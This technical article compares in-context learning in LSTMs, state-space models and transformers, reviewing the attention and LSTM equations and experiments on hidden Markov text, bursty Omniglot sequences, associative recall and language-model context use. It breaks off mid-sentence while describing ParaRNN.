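# In-context learning in recurrent networks and transformers

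## Attention, recurrent state and in-context learning

In-context learning is a neural network's ability to use earlier parts of its input to perform better later in the same input, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations, and then another English word, will often supply the French. The ability drew wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 is a transformer, a network built around attention, an operation that passes information directly from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Most research on in-context learning has since dealt with transformers. Before transformers, recurrent networks dominated text processing. A recurrent network processes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and stores everything it keeps from earlier tokens in a fixed-size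 set of numbers, its recurrent state. The best-known kind, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, dates from the 1990s. Newer kinds, such as Mamba, have competed with transformers since 2023.

Recurrent networks also learn in context, but they do so least well when a task requires exact lookup of something earlier in the input. In *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained thirteen architectures, including the LSTM and two other classical recurrent networks, from scratch on small artificial problems. All thirteen learned to solve at least the easier versions from examples in the prompt. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested two Mamba models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on retrieving one phone number from a synthetic phonebook, a task on which transformers do much better. Accuracy fell as the phonebook grew, even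 though the prompt named the person before the first entry, so the models could in principle have ignored all the other entries.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the term "in-context learning" covers two different measurements. The first is few-shot performance, which is a model's accuracy on a specific task when the prompt contains several solved examples and one unsolved one. The second is how much a language model's loss falls as the context grows, which can be measured without a specific task. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In ordinary text this loss tends to fall at later positions, and the size of the fall shows how much the model uses the earlier tokens.

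Olsson and colleagues summarized the fall in loss with an in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score is better, though some later work reverses the sign. If the loss falls by 0.4 (in natural logarithms), the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, in the geometric mean. Olsson and colleagues chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily for contexts of 512 tokens, though the language and type of document are usually clear by the 50th token. They report that other positions led to the same conclusions.

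A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other because the score pools every use of context, including topic, names, formatting and phrases that recur word for word, while a few-shot test isolates the inference of a rule from examples. A network that reuses names and phrases well may show a large fall in loss and still fail to work out that the word pairs in a prompt are antonyms. The score is also a difference between losses at two positions, so a model that improves equally at both gains nothing, while a model with high loss at the earlier position has more room to improve. This matters when comparing different architectures. Few-shot accuracy is also ambiguous, because the examples may teach the model a new rule or only indicate which of the tasks it already knows is wanted. In the second case, accuracy depends heavily on in-weights learning, the knowledge that training stored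 in the weights.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, showed that the two measures can depend mainly on different attention heads within the same model. Attention heads are the units that read from earlier positions. In twelve transformer language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they disabled heads by replacing each one's output with its average. Few-shot accuracy, measured on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, fell sharply when they removed "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. The fall in loss over ordinary text depended more on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Induction heads mattered more for this measure only in models with at least roughly 345 million parameters, and the gap between the two types of head narrowed as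 size increased further. All twelve models were transformers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two measures also depend on different mechanisms in a recurrent network.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition, which covers any sequence task in which context non-trivially lowers later loss. This includes following instructions, adopting a role from a prompt and even matching a pronoun to its noun. The paper's minimal case is a network that holds a vector over a delay and then reproduces it, including vectors that never occurred in training. LSTMs clearly meet this definition, since their inventors designed them to remember inputs over a delay. It is harder to determine which uses of context they manage, and how well.

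### The attention equation

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. Each layer holds one vector $x_t$ for every position $t$ in the text. An attention head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to produce a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The query expresses what position $t$ needs, the key what a position offers for matching, and the value the content that a match delivers. The head's output at position $t$ is

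$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_t^\top k_s / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\!\left(q_t^\top k_r / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}.$$

The dot product $q_t^\top k_s$ measures how well the query at position $t$ matches the key at position $s$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key, keeps these scores from growing with $d_k$. The whole fraction is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head returns the weighted average of the values. The condition $s \le t$ excludes later tokens from the sum.

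Because the softmax takes exponentials, a key that scores moderately higher than the rest receives nearly all the weight. If one key out of a thousand scores 10 after scaling and the rest score 0, that key receives about 96 percent of the weight, and the output is nearly a copy of its value. This makes attention suited to exact lookup. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices (the original transformer had eight, with 64 components each), and then applies a feed-forward network to each position separately. Attention is therefore the only operation in a transformer language model that moves information from one position to another.

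### The LSTM equations

An LSTM has no such direct route to the past. At each step it combines the current input $x_t$ with its own previous output $h_{t-1}$. In the notation of Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, written for a whole layer of memory cells, the update is

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
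z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $R$ and the vectors $b$ are learned weights, and $\odot$ is componentwise multiplication. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ gives values between 0 and 1, so each gate sets the fraction of each component that passes through. The cell state $c_t$ is the long-term store. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old store is kept, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate content $z_t$ is added. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the store passes to the hidden state $h_t$, which goes to the next layer and back into the gates at the next step.

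The cell state was designed to change by addition because, in earlier recurrent networks, the training signal shrank towards zero as it passed back through many steps. A cell with its forget gate near 1 and its input gate near 0 keeps its content almost intact, but over long stretches the forget gate must be very close to 1. A forget gate held at 0.99 leaves 37 percent of the original content after a hundred steps, while one held at 0.9 leaves almost none.

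Every gate in an LSTM depends on $h_{t-1}$, so the network has to process its input in order, which makes training on large amounts of text slow. State-space models such as Mamba compute their gates from the current token's representation alone and apply no squashing function to the state. The resulting update is linear, $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ with output $y_t = C_t^\top h_t$, and suits parallel training. Linear attention drops the softmax from attention, so the sum over past tokens can be stored in a single matrix with the update $M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ and the output $y_t = M_t q_t$ (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, *Nested Learning*, 2025).

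### A growing record and a fixed-size state

When a transformer generates text, it stores the key and value of every past token at every layer in a key-value cache, which grows with each token. A recurrent network keeps one state and overwrites it at each step. A transformer layer of width 512, the width of the original model, adds 1,024 numbers to the cache per token, or about a million after 1,000 tokens. An LSTM layer with 512 cells carries 1,024 numbers in total (its cell state and hidden state), however long the text. Designs with a matrix for a state fall between these in size. Beck and colleagues proposed one, the mLSTM, whose state has $d^2 + d$ numbers per layer for width $d$, according to *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026). At width 512 that is 262,656 numbers, which the cache exceeds at the 257th token.

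The two memories also differ in when they select information. Attention selects when it reads, with the query available and every past token still stored. A recurrent network must select when it writes, often before the input indicates what a later query will need. Beck and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a search task in which the network receives a reference vector, scans a sequence for the vector most similar to it, and at the end returns the value attached to the best match. Their LSTM had trouble replacing a stored value when a closer match appeared. Since the network received the reference vector at the start, the difficulty was in revising the stored value, not in predicting what information would be needed.

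Because a transformer attends to a record of the earlier tokens, its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrent network's grows in proportion to the length. But recurrent networks have more difficulty relating distant tokens. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that an attention layer connects any two positions in a constant number of steps, whereas in a recurrent layer a signal from the first token passes through on the order of $n$ updates to reach the $n$th, and long paths make a dependency harder to learn.

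Whether a fixed-size state is a disadvantage depends on the task. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) compared idealised versions of both families on a prediction problem, measuring how much loss each accumulated beyond that of the best possible predictor. Softmax attention matched the state-space model with exponentially less width when the problem required finding a past item by its content. But the simplest state-space model did better than the simplest linear attention at keeping an up-to-date estimate from a stream of noisy observations.

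### What a mechanistic account is

Different computations can produce the same answers, so a network's accuracy on a task does not show how it solves the task. A mechanistic account describes the parts inside the trained network and the steps by which they turn earlier input into a better prediction. Researchers test such an account by intervening on the network. In ablation, they disable a part and measure what stops working. In patching, they copy an internal value from one run into another and check whether the behaviour from the first run appears in the second.

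Yarden and colleagues used patching to test whether Mamba's gates affect its accuracy on phonebook prompts. They ran each prompt twice, once unchanged and once with the wanted entry marked by the word "target" in front of it, which raised accuracy considerably. Copying the gate values for the wanted number's ten digits from the marked run into the unmarked one raised accuracy almost to the marked level, and copying in the other direction lowered it again. These results show that the gate values affected accuracy, which a correlation alone would not have shown.

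Interventions can also mislead. When Yin and Steinhardt first removed induction heads, few-shot accuracy dropped more than it did after random removals. But some of those heads also ranked high as function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared these, removing the other induction heads from models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as random removal did. Olsson and colleagues claimed strong causal evidence only for small transformers and relied mainly on correlation for large ones.

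### Representation, training and emergence

A statement such as "LSTMs cannot learn in context" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Representation concerns whether any setting of the weights would let the architecture solve the task, which can be answered theoretically. Arda and colleagues let all the weights vary freely, so their results describe the best network in each family rather than the one training would produce.

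Training concerns whether the usual procedure finds such a setting. Lee and colleagues found some of their classical recurrent networks competitive with modern architectures, but only under a few combinations of hyperparameters, the values (such as the learning rate) that an experimenter fixes before training. A single failed run with an LSTM is thus weak evidence about what LSTMs can do. The Mamba result bears on both representation and training. When Yarden and colleagues scaled up the gates at the wanted digits, accuracy became nearly perfect, so the state could hold the number and the network could read it out. But the experimenters knew where the digits were, so their intervention does not prove that some set of weights would open the gates there unaided. They attribute the failure partly to the architecture, in which information about relevance needs several layers to reach the gates.

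In-context learning is emergent when it appears without direct training for it. In the main tasks of Lee and colleagues, every prompt contained a new problem, so a network could reduce the loss only by using the examples. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) describes networks trained to label images from 1,600 classes. In 90 percent of the training sequences, the class to be labelled also appeared earlier in the sequence, so a network could either memorise the labels or read them from the context. The transformer acquired in-context learning. Recurrent networks of the same depth, parameter count and hidden size, including LSTMs, never did, despite a thorough hyperparameter search. They were also worse at memorising, so their failure can't be explained simply by their having memorised the labels instead. This result is compatible with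 an LSTM succeeding on the tasks of Lee and colleagues, because those tasks could not be solved by memorising.

The distinction between direct training and emergence is less clear for language models. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training on any sequences in which context helps prediction amounts to meta-training, that is, training on many small learning problems so that the network learns to learn from its input. Ordinary text qualifies even though it isn't arranged as tasks with worked examples, because a model trained on it, whether a transformer or an LSTM, predicts better with each way of using context that it learns.

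## LSTMs on controlled in-context tasks

Researchers trained recurrent networks to learn from their input well before the term "in-context learning" was in use. In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained LSTMs to learn functions this way. In 2016, Santoro and colleagues compared how well an LSTM and a network with an external memory could recognise image classes from a few examples. In the same year, Wang and colleagues and, separately, Duan and colleagues applied recurrent networks to reinforcement learning, where the feedback is a reward rather than a correct answer.

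These were all cases of meta-training. In the image version, the experimenter shuffled the labels assigned to the classes before every training sequence, so knowing a class's label in one sequence didn't help predict it in the next.

GPT-3 acquired in-context learning without meta-training. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues point out that the ability appeared in language models just as transformers were replacing recurrent networks, which left it unclear whether the new architecture or the training data was responsible. Two groups compared LSTMs and transformers trained on artificial data, also without meta-training, and got opposite results. The LSTM beat every transformer in one experiment, but the recurrent networks failed in the other, which was Chan and colleagues' image-labelling experiment.

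### Text from five hidden Markov models

The favourable result comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They generated text with hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a visible token at each step. They used five such models, which they called concepts, with the same states and tokens but different probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each training document was 10,240 tokens long and came from a single concept. The concept was not identified in the text, so a network had to infer it to predict the document well.

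Each hidden state combined one of ten entities with one of ten properties. If the entity were Albert Einstein, the properties might include his name, nationality and occupation. A table gave the token for each combination, and because the table never changed, a network could store it in its weights. The entity stayed the same from one token to the next at least 90 percent of the time, while the property changed according to the concept. One concept might usually lead from name to nationality, and another from name to occupation.

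At test time, the network received prompts of up to 64 short examples separated by a delimiter, followed by an example with its last token missing. The examples all came from the same concept and started at the same property. The network had not seen this kind of text in training, and it is improbable under the training distribution because it jumps at each delimiter, for instance from one person's nationality to another person's name.

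Xie and colleagues proved that a perfect model of the training text would nevertheless learn from these prompts. With $\theta$ for a concept and $y$ for the missing token, such a model predicts

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Each example raises the probability of the concepts that predicted it well and lowers that of the others. The jumps at the delimiters add misleading evidence, so the proof needs a condition. If $\theta^*$ is the true concept and every example has $k$ tokens, each wrong concept $\theta$ must satisfy

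$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how far the two concepts differ, on average, in their predictions of an example's $j$th token. The terms on the right bound the error that comes from the start of an example and from the delimiter. When the condition holds, the probability of the wrong concepts falls exponentially with the number of examples, and the error rate approaches the lowest possible. Longer examples add terms on the left and none on the right, so they make the condition easier to meet. The proof makes no assumption about architecture, so it applies to any LSTM or transformer that has learned the training distribution.

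In the experiments, both architectures became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three vocabulary sizes, with 64 examples of length 10, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Parameters | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2 | 67.4 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 |
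| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7 | 88.7 | 98.1 |
| LSTM, 6 layers | 28 million | 95.8 | 95.8 | 99.2 |

Part of the LSTM's lead over the smallest transformer reflects a better model of the text. At a vocabulary of 50, the LSTM's loss on held-out documents was 1.35 and the small transformer's was 1.50. But the two larger transformers reached 1.33, slightly better than the LSTM, and their accuracy on the prompts was at least 11 percentage points lower. So the LSTM must also have been better at the prompts themselves. Xie and colleagues suggested that this may be because LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models, but left the question open. Training also differed, with ten passes over the data for the LSTMs and five for the transformers.

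The LSTM's lead over the larger transformers almost disappeared with a vocabulary of 150 tokens instead of 50. The table of tokens had 90 cells to fill besides the delimiters. With 50 tokens, each token filled nearly two cells on average, so a single token often left the hidden state uncertain. With 150 tokens, there was much less ambiguity. This suggests that the LSTM was furthest ahead where the network had to combine evidence from several tokens to identify the state.

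The successful networks in this experiment used the prompt to select one of five concepts they had learned in training. When Xie and colleagues tested the four-layer transformer on prompts from five new concepts, in-context learning failed. It also failed when all the training documents came from one concept, and when the transitions in them were random. An exact predictor needs to track only the joint probabilities of five concepts and a hundred hidden states, or 500 numbers, however long the prompt is. The LSTM had 768 cells in each of its six layers, so its fixed-size state was no obvious handicap.

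### Bursty sequences of labelled characters

Chan and colleagues investigated whether burstiness, a property of natural data, causes in-context learning. An item is bursty if its occurrences come in clusters. A rare surname, for example, may be absent from thousands of articles and then appear twenty times in one. When a rare word recurs within a short stretch of text, its earlier occurrences help predict the later ones, while the model's weights may hold little information about the word.

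To reproduce this, Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the network had to predict. In a bursty sequence, the query's class appeared three times among the eight. A second class also appeared three times, so the network could not succeed by giving the most common label. In the other sequences, the images were random. Every class kept the same label throughout training, unlike in meta-training.

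A separate test distinguished in-context learning from memorising. It used characters that were absent from training, with four drawings of each of two classes, and assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the classes at random, so the network could learn the correct label only from the context. The score was how often the network preferred the correct label to the other one, so guessing gave 50 percent.

In transformers, in-context learning grew stronger as the share of bursty sequences rose and as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and it needed both burstiness and many classes. It also grew stronger when each class had several possible labels, with one applying throughout a given sequence, which makes the data more like meta-training because a memorised label is no longer reliable. In some runs in-context learning appeared early and then weakened as the transformer came to rely on its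 weights. In-context learning and recall from the weights coexisted when a few classes were very common and most were rare, roughly matching the distribution of words in natural language.

The recurrent networks were trained on only one of these mixtures, with 1,600 equally common classes and 90 percent bursty sequences. Chan and colleagues trained 90 networks: 30 transformers, 30 LSTMs and 30 simple recurrent networks. Half of each type had two layers and half had twelve, and each run used a different learning rate and warm-up period (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises). At twelve layers, the LSTMs had about 628,000 parameters and the transformers 831,000. No recurrent network rose above chance on the new characters.

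### Thirteen architectures on the same tasks

Lee and colleagues investigated the disagreement with a much larger set of experiments. In their simplest task, associative recall, the prompt lists key-value pairs and ends with a key whose value the network must return. The pairing was new in every prompt. Training prompts held up to 31 complete pairs before the final query, and the number of symbols set the difficulty. Each architecture had 243 training runs across this task and two others, with different learning rates, depths, difficulties and random seeds. Smaller architectures such as the LSTM had 81 more runs at about 500,000 parameters, to make the comparison fairer.

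The table gives the fraction of correct answers after 31 pairs. In each cell, the first number is for the run that did best in validation, and the second is the average over all runs. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM. The transformer is a small network with Meta's Llama 2 design, trained from scratch.

| Architecture | 20 symbols | 30 symbols | 40 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
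| Simple recurrent network | 0.98 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.40 / 0.11 |
| LSTM | 0.99 / 0.46 | 0.91 / 0.29 | 0.74 / 0.16 |
| GRU | 0.99 / 0.66 | 0.90 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.24 |
| Transformer | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.80 |

Keys came up at random, so some prompts ended with a key that had not appeared before, and even the transformer could not answer all of these prompts. The best LSTM matched the transformer with 20 and 30 symbols and came fairly close with 40. On average the LSTM did far worse at every symbol count, while the transformer's average stayed close to its best result.

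The models' ranking changed on prompts longer than those in training. With 20 symbols and 1,023 pairs in the prompt, the best LSTM still answered 99 percent of queries correctly, while the transformer in the table fell to 5 percent. Much of this drop came from the way transformers represent position. Lee and colleagues found that transformers with no position information, or with the sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer, could stay near perfect on long prompts even with 40 symbols. The LSTM's accuracy fell to 24 percent with 40 symbols at the same prompt length.

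A similar pattern appeared in linear regression, where the network receives pairs of a vector $x$ and a number $w^\top x$ and must predict the number for a new $x$. Each prompt uses a new hidden $w$. With vectors of 5 components, the best LSTM's squared error rounded to zero after 15 examples and stayed there through 1,023. With 20 components, its error after 31 examples was 4.39. Always answering zero would give an error of about 20, so the LSTM had clearly learned from the examples. It used them less efficiently than the transformers and Mamba, which were nearly perfect at that point and matched ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

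Lee and colleagues then repeated the Omniglot experiment with all their architectures. In their best runs, the LSTM, the GRU and the simple recurrent network learned in context when 90 or 100 percent of the training sequences were bursty, and the GRU also did so at 50 percent. This contradicts the earlier finding that recurrent networks never learn in context. On average, though, all three failed, and Lee and colleagues attributed the successes to luck with the hyperparameters.

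If success is that rare, the two experiments are easier to reconcile. RetNet, an architecture related to linear attention that struggled in the same way, learned in context in 2 of Lee and colleagues' 108 runs. At that rate, a set of 30 runs, the number Chan and colleagues gave the LSTM, would contain no success 57 percent of the time. Chan and colleagues also sampled learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.00001 and 0.1, so only about a quarter of their runs would fall between 0.0001 and 0.001, the range that Lee and colleagues used. The original negative result is therefore good evidence that LSTMs rarely acquire in-context learning from such data, but weak evidence that they cannot.

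In their last experiments, Lee and colleagues moved from artificial tasks to language. They trained models of about 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger language models. The transformers and Mamba had the best in-context learning scores. The LSTM and a convolutional network had similar overall losses but considerably different scores, so overall loss alone did not determine how much a model gained from context. In most of the architectures, the score improved abruptly during training, as Olsson and colleagues had observed in transformers when induction heads formed. Most of the thirteen architectures have no attention heads, so Lee and colleagues asked what plays the role of induction heads in them.

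Lee and colleagues also gave these models a few-shot task in plain English. Each example described an event in a girl's life and then stated whether she was happy or sad. Accuracy improved with the first few examples and soon levelled off. The researchers suspected that the examples had only taught the models to answer with one of the two words. To check whether the models could learn a new rule, they swapped the words, so that pleasant events made the girl sad. Most architectures failed this version, with the notable exception of Hyena, which relies on long convolutions rather than attention or a classical recurrent state. At this scale, difficulty in learning a new rule from text was not limited to recurrent networks.

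### Why the results conflict

The two original experiments differed in what the network had to take from its context. In the hidden Markov text, all 64 examples reflected the same rule, so losing the details of any one of them had little effect. In the Omniglot test, the network had to link particular drawings to arbitrary labels and then match a new drawing to the right one. The recall results suggest that this kind of task is harder for LSTMs, since their accuracy fell further behind the transformer's as the number of symbols grew. But the Omniglot test involved only two classes with four examples each, and the best LSTMs easily recalled more pairs than that. The number of items to store can therefore hardly explain a complete failure, although matching handwriting is harder than matching identical symbols.

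Another possible explanation is that LSTMs learn in context only if they are meta-trained. The results of Xie and colleagues count against this in its simple form, because their LSTMs learned in context without having seen a prompt made of separate examples during training. However, the two training sets differed in whether a network could do well without using the context. Predicting the hidden Markov text well required inferring the concept from earlier tokens, whereas a network could answer every Omniglot training query by memorising all 1,600 labels. In the repeated experiment, every run reached nearly perfect training accuracy but few recurrent networks learned in context, which suggests that they usually memorised the labels. When memorising was impossible, as in associative recall, LSTMs learned from context more readily.

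Memorising is not the whole explanation either, because the recurrent networks in the original Omniglot experiment memorised no better than the transformers. This suggests a more general difficulty in training recurrent networks. Stacking many recurrent layers may be one cause, but depth alone does not explain the results, since the two-layer LSTMs failed as completely as the twelve-layer ones, while the six-layer LSTM on hidden Markov text did very well. That LSTM was also wider, with 768 cells per layer against 64. The networks of Lee and colleagues were mostly 64 cells wide and sometimes succeeded, so a narrow LSTM can learn in context, although a wider one might do so more reliably.

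The evidence best fits a combination of these causes. LSTMs can learn both kinds of task, but in training they learn the in-context solution less reliably than transformers do, and least often when they can also reduce the loss by memorising. No single experiment here isolates that combination. The most direct test would be to train LSTMs on the Omniglot sequences while varying the number of possible labels per class, which Chan and colleagues did only with transformers.

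### Networks with neither attention nor recurrence

Some networks learn in context without attention or recurrent state. Lee and colleagues tested thirteen architectures, including two convolutional networks, which combine each token with a fixed number of preceding ones. Both solved the easiest version of associative recall almost perfectly. On the Omniglot task, the network that computes new combining weights at each token succeeded in its best run. The other, which uses the same weights at every position, was the only architecture that never learned in context on that task. Lee and colleagues suspected that the fixed weights were the reason.

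Tong and Pehlevan (2024) reported that multilayer perceptrons, which are ordinary feed-forward networks with no mechanism for handling sequences, also learn regression and classification tasks in context. Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026) simulated mixtures of reacting chemicals instead of standard neural networks in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*.

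Their input was a list of context items and a query, each a short vector, joined into one long vector $z$. The query was an exact copy of one of the items, and the network had to indicate which. The input set the speed of each chemical reaction according to

$$k_r = \exp(K_r^\top z),$$

where $K_r$ is a vector of learned weights for reaction $r$. The reactions then ran until the concentrations stopped changing, and a learned linear readout converted the concentrations into an answer. After training on items from 128 classes, the simulated networks came close to 100 percent accuracy on items from entirely new classes.

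A transformer would solve this task by comparing the query with each item separately. The chemical network makes no separate comparisons, because every reaction depends on a weighted sum over the whole input. Floyd and colleagues call its method subspace projection. Inputs in which the query equals the first item form one region of the space of possible inputs, those in which it equals the second form another, and so on. Training arranges the vectors $K_r$ so that inputs from each region lead to a recognisable pattern of concentrations.

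The smallest case shows why this takes a certain number of reactions. With two items that are single numbers, $z = (z_1, z_2, z_q)$, and two chemicals A and B, the first chemical's share at the end is

$$C_A = \frac{\exp(A^\top z)}{\exp(A^\top z) + \exp(B^\top z)},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two learned vectors. Chemical A dominates when $(A-B)^\top z$ is positive. If every number in the input changes sign, the query still matches the same item, but the other chemical now dominates. The dominant chemical therefore cannot indicate the match for all inputs, and in the simulations accuracy stalled at about 50 percent. It rose when Floyd and colleagues restricted training to inputs in which the query was the larger of the two numbers. With three chemicals there are six reactions, enough to cover both cases for each item, and the network succeeded without the restriction.

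For larger networks, Floyd and colleagues estimated how many adjustable weights the method needs. With $N_c$ items of dimension $D$, there are $2N_c$ half-regions to cover. Each requires a vector of length $(N_c+1)D$, so the total is $2N_c(N_c+1)D$ weights. A network of $N_n$ chemicals with all possible reactions has $N_n(N_n-1)(N_c+1)D$ weights. When they removed connections at random, the estimate predicted fairly well whether the best networks could still reach high accuracy. Networks in which chemicals compete for a shared resource sometimes needed fewer weights, because they could treat one answer as the default.

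These results show that a network without attention can compare a query with its context, but they do not test memory, because the chemical network receives the whole context at once. It needs more weights for each additional item. The task is also easier than the Omniglot test, since the network only has to identify the matching item, not return a label stored with it.

Training data affected the chemical networks much as it did transformers. When trained on few classes with little variation within each, the networks did well on new samples from those classes but poorly on new classes. Like the transformers that Chan and colleagues trained on too few characters, they had memorised the classes instead of learning to compare.

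## Recurrent language models trained on text

A network has less need to use distant context when trained on ordinary text than when trained on the artificial tasks. The last few words are often enough for a fairly good prediction, and earlier text helps only occasionally. An LSTM that can learn from examples when nothing else will reduce its loss may therefore never do so when trained on books and web pages. In 2018 and 2020, researchers measured how much of the preceding text LSTM language models used.

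### How much context an LSTM uses

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, trained a standard LSTM language model and then altered its input at test time. They used two small collections of text, 0.9 million tokens from *Wall Street Journal* articles and 2.1 million tokens from Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 60 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 60 equally likely words. Their models reached about 59 on the news articles and 67 on Wikipedia.

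In the first experiment they gave the LSTM only the most recent tokens and increased the number until perplexity came within about 1 percent of its value with all the preceding text. This took 150 tokens on the news articles and 250 on Wikipedia. Changing the network's size or dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training) changed the perplexity but not the useful range of context. That range did vary with the word to be predicted. For words that occurred at least 800 times in the training text, context beyond the last 50 tokens made no difference, while rarer words benefited from more than 200. For determiners such as "the", the last ten were enough.

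The LSTM used the distant part of this range more crudely than the nearby part. When Khandelwal and colleagues shuffled or reversed all the tokens more than 50 back, the loss hardly changed, but it rose when they replaced those tokens with random text from the training set. The state therefore carried some record of which words had occurred far back, but very little about their order. The LSTM had never trained on shuffled text, which should if anything have exaggerated the effect of shuffling, so finding such a small effect is more convincing.

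The researchers also tested copying, which is closer to in-context learning. They selected words that had already appeared in the context and deleted the earlier appearances. If a word had appeared within the last 50 tokens, deleting it there raised the loss far more than deleting all the text beyond 50 tokens. If it had appeared only further back, deleting it raised the loss less than deleting all the distant text, and replacing it with another word had no effect. The distant text as a whole helped, probably by indicating the topic, but the LSTM was not retrieving the particular word from it.

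Adding a neural cache helped most with these distant words. A neural cache stores each past word with the network's internal representation at that point, and raises the probability of words whose stored representation resembles the current one. Like attention, it keeps a record that grows with the text and selects from it when predicting a word. This improvement shows that the distant words were useful for prediction and that the LSTM's state was not supplying them.

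These results are only weak evidence that recurrent networks would struggle with few-shot prompts, which usually run well past 50 tokens and require the network to remember which answer belonged to which question. A network trained on two million tokens has had little chance to learn to do this.

### Loss at each position

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on WebText2, a collection of about 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. WebText2 is roughly ten thousand times the size of the Wikipedia collection in the earlier study. They used contexts of 1,024 tokens and compared the loss of LSTMs and transformers with similar numbers of parameters at different positions in the context.

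Near the start of the context, the LSTMs predicted as well as the transformers. But the LSTMs' loss stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' loss kept falling through the whole context, approximately as a power law in token position. It fell faster in larger transformers, which Kaplan and colleagues took as a sign that larger models recognise patterns from less text.

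Olsson and colleagues later summarised this comparison in their in-context learning score. An LSTM whose loss levels off before the 100th token would score poorly because its loss would barely fall between the 100th and 500th tokens. A lower starting loss would not explain the poor score, since both architectures started with about the same loss and the transformers did better only as the context grew.

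Much of the difference between a plateau before 100 tokens and a useful range of 150 to 250 comes from the studies' different measures. A 1 percent change in perplexity is a change of 0.01 in loss, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeated training runs of the same model differ by about 0.02. A gain that small, spread over a hundred positions, would be hard to see on a curve of loss against position. Both studies are consistent with an LSTM that benefits mostly from the nearest text and a little from the topic of earlier text.

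It is less clear whether the architecture or the amount of training causes the plateau. Kaplan and colleagues observed that transformers learn short-range patterns before longer-range ones. A network that learned more slowly, or stopped training earlier, might therefore match a transformer at the 20th token and trail it at the 500th, even if it could catch up with more training. This is most likely to happen with LSTMs, because they are so slow to train. The networks in the position-by-position comparison had at most about 300 million parameters, while the same study included transformers with 1.5 billion. The study does not show whether a much larger LSTM, trained for longer, would continue to improve past the 100th token, or whether it would learn from few-shot prompts as GPT-3 did.

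### LSTM descendants with seven billion parameters

Since 2025, two groups have trained variants of the LSTM with 7 billion parameters. They used different methods to overcome the slowness of step-by-step training, and both changed the LSTM in the process.

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, kept the nonlinear recurrence and found a way to compute it in parallel. Suppose the network's update is $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. Instead of computing the states one after another, they treat the states at all $L$ positions as the unknowns in a single system of equations,

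$$h_t - f(h_{t-1}, x_t) = 0, \qquad t = 1, \dots, L,$$

and solve it with Newton's method, which improves a guess in repeated rounds. Each round starts from a guess for every state, measures the error $r_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t) - h_t$ at every position, and computes a correction

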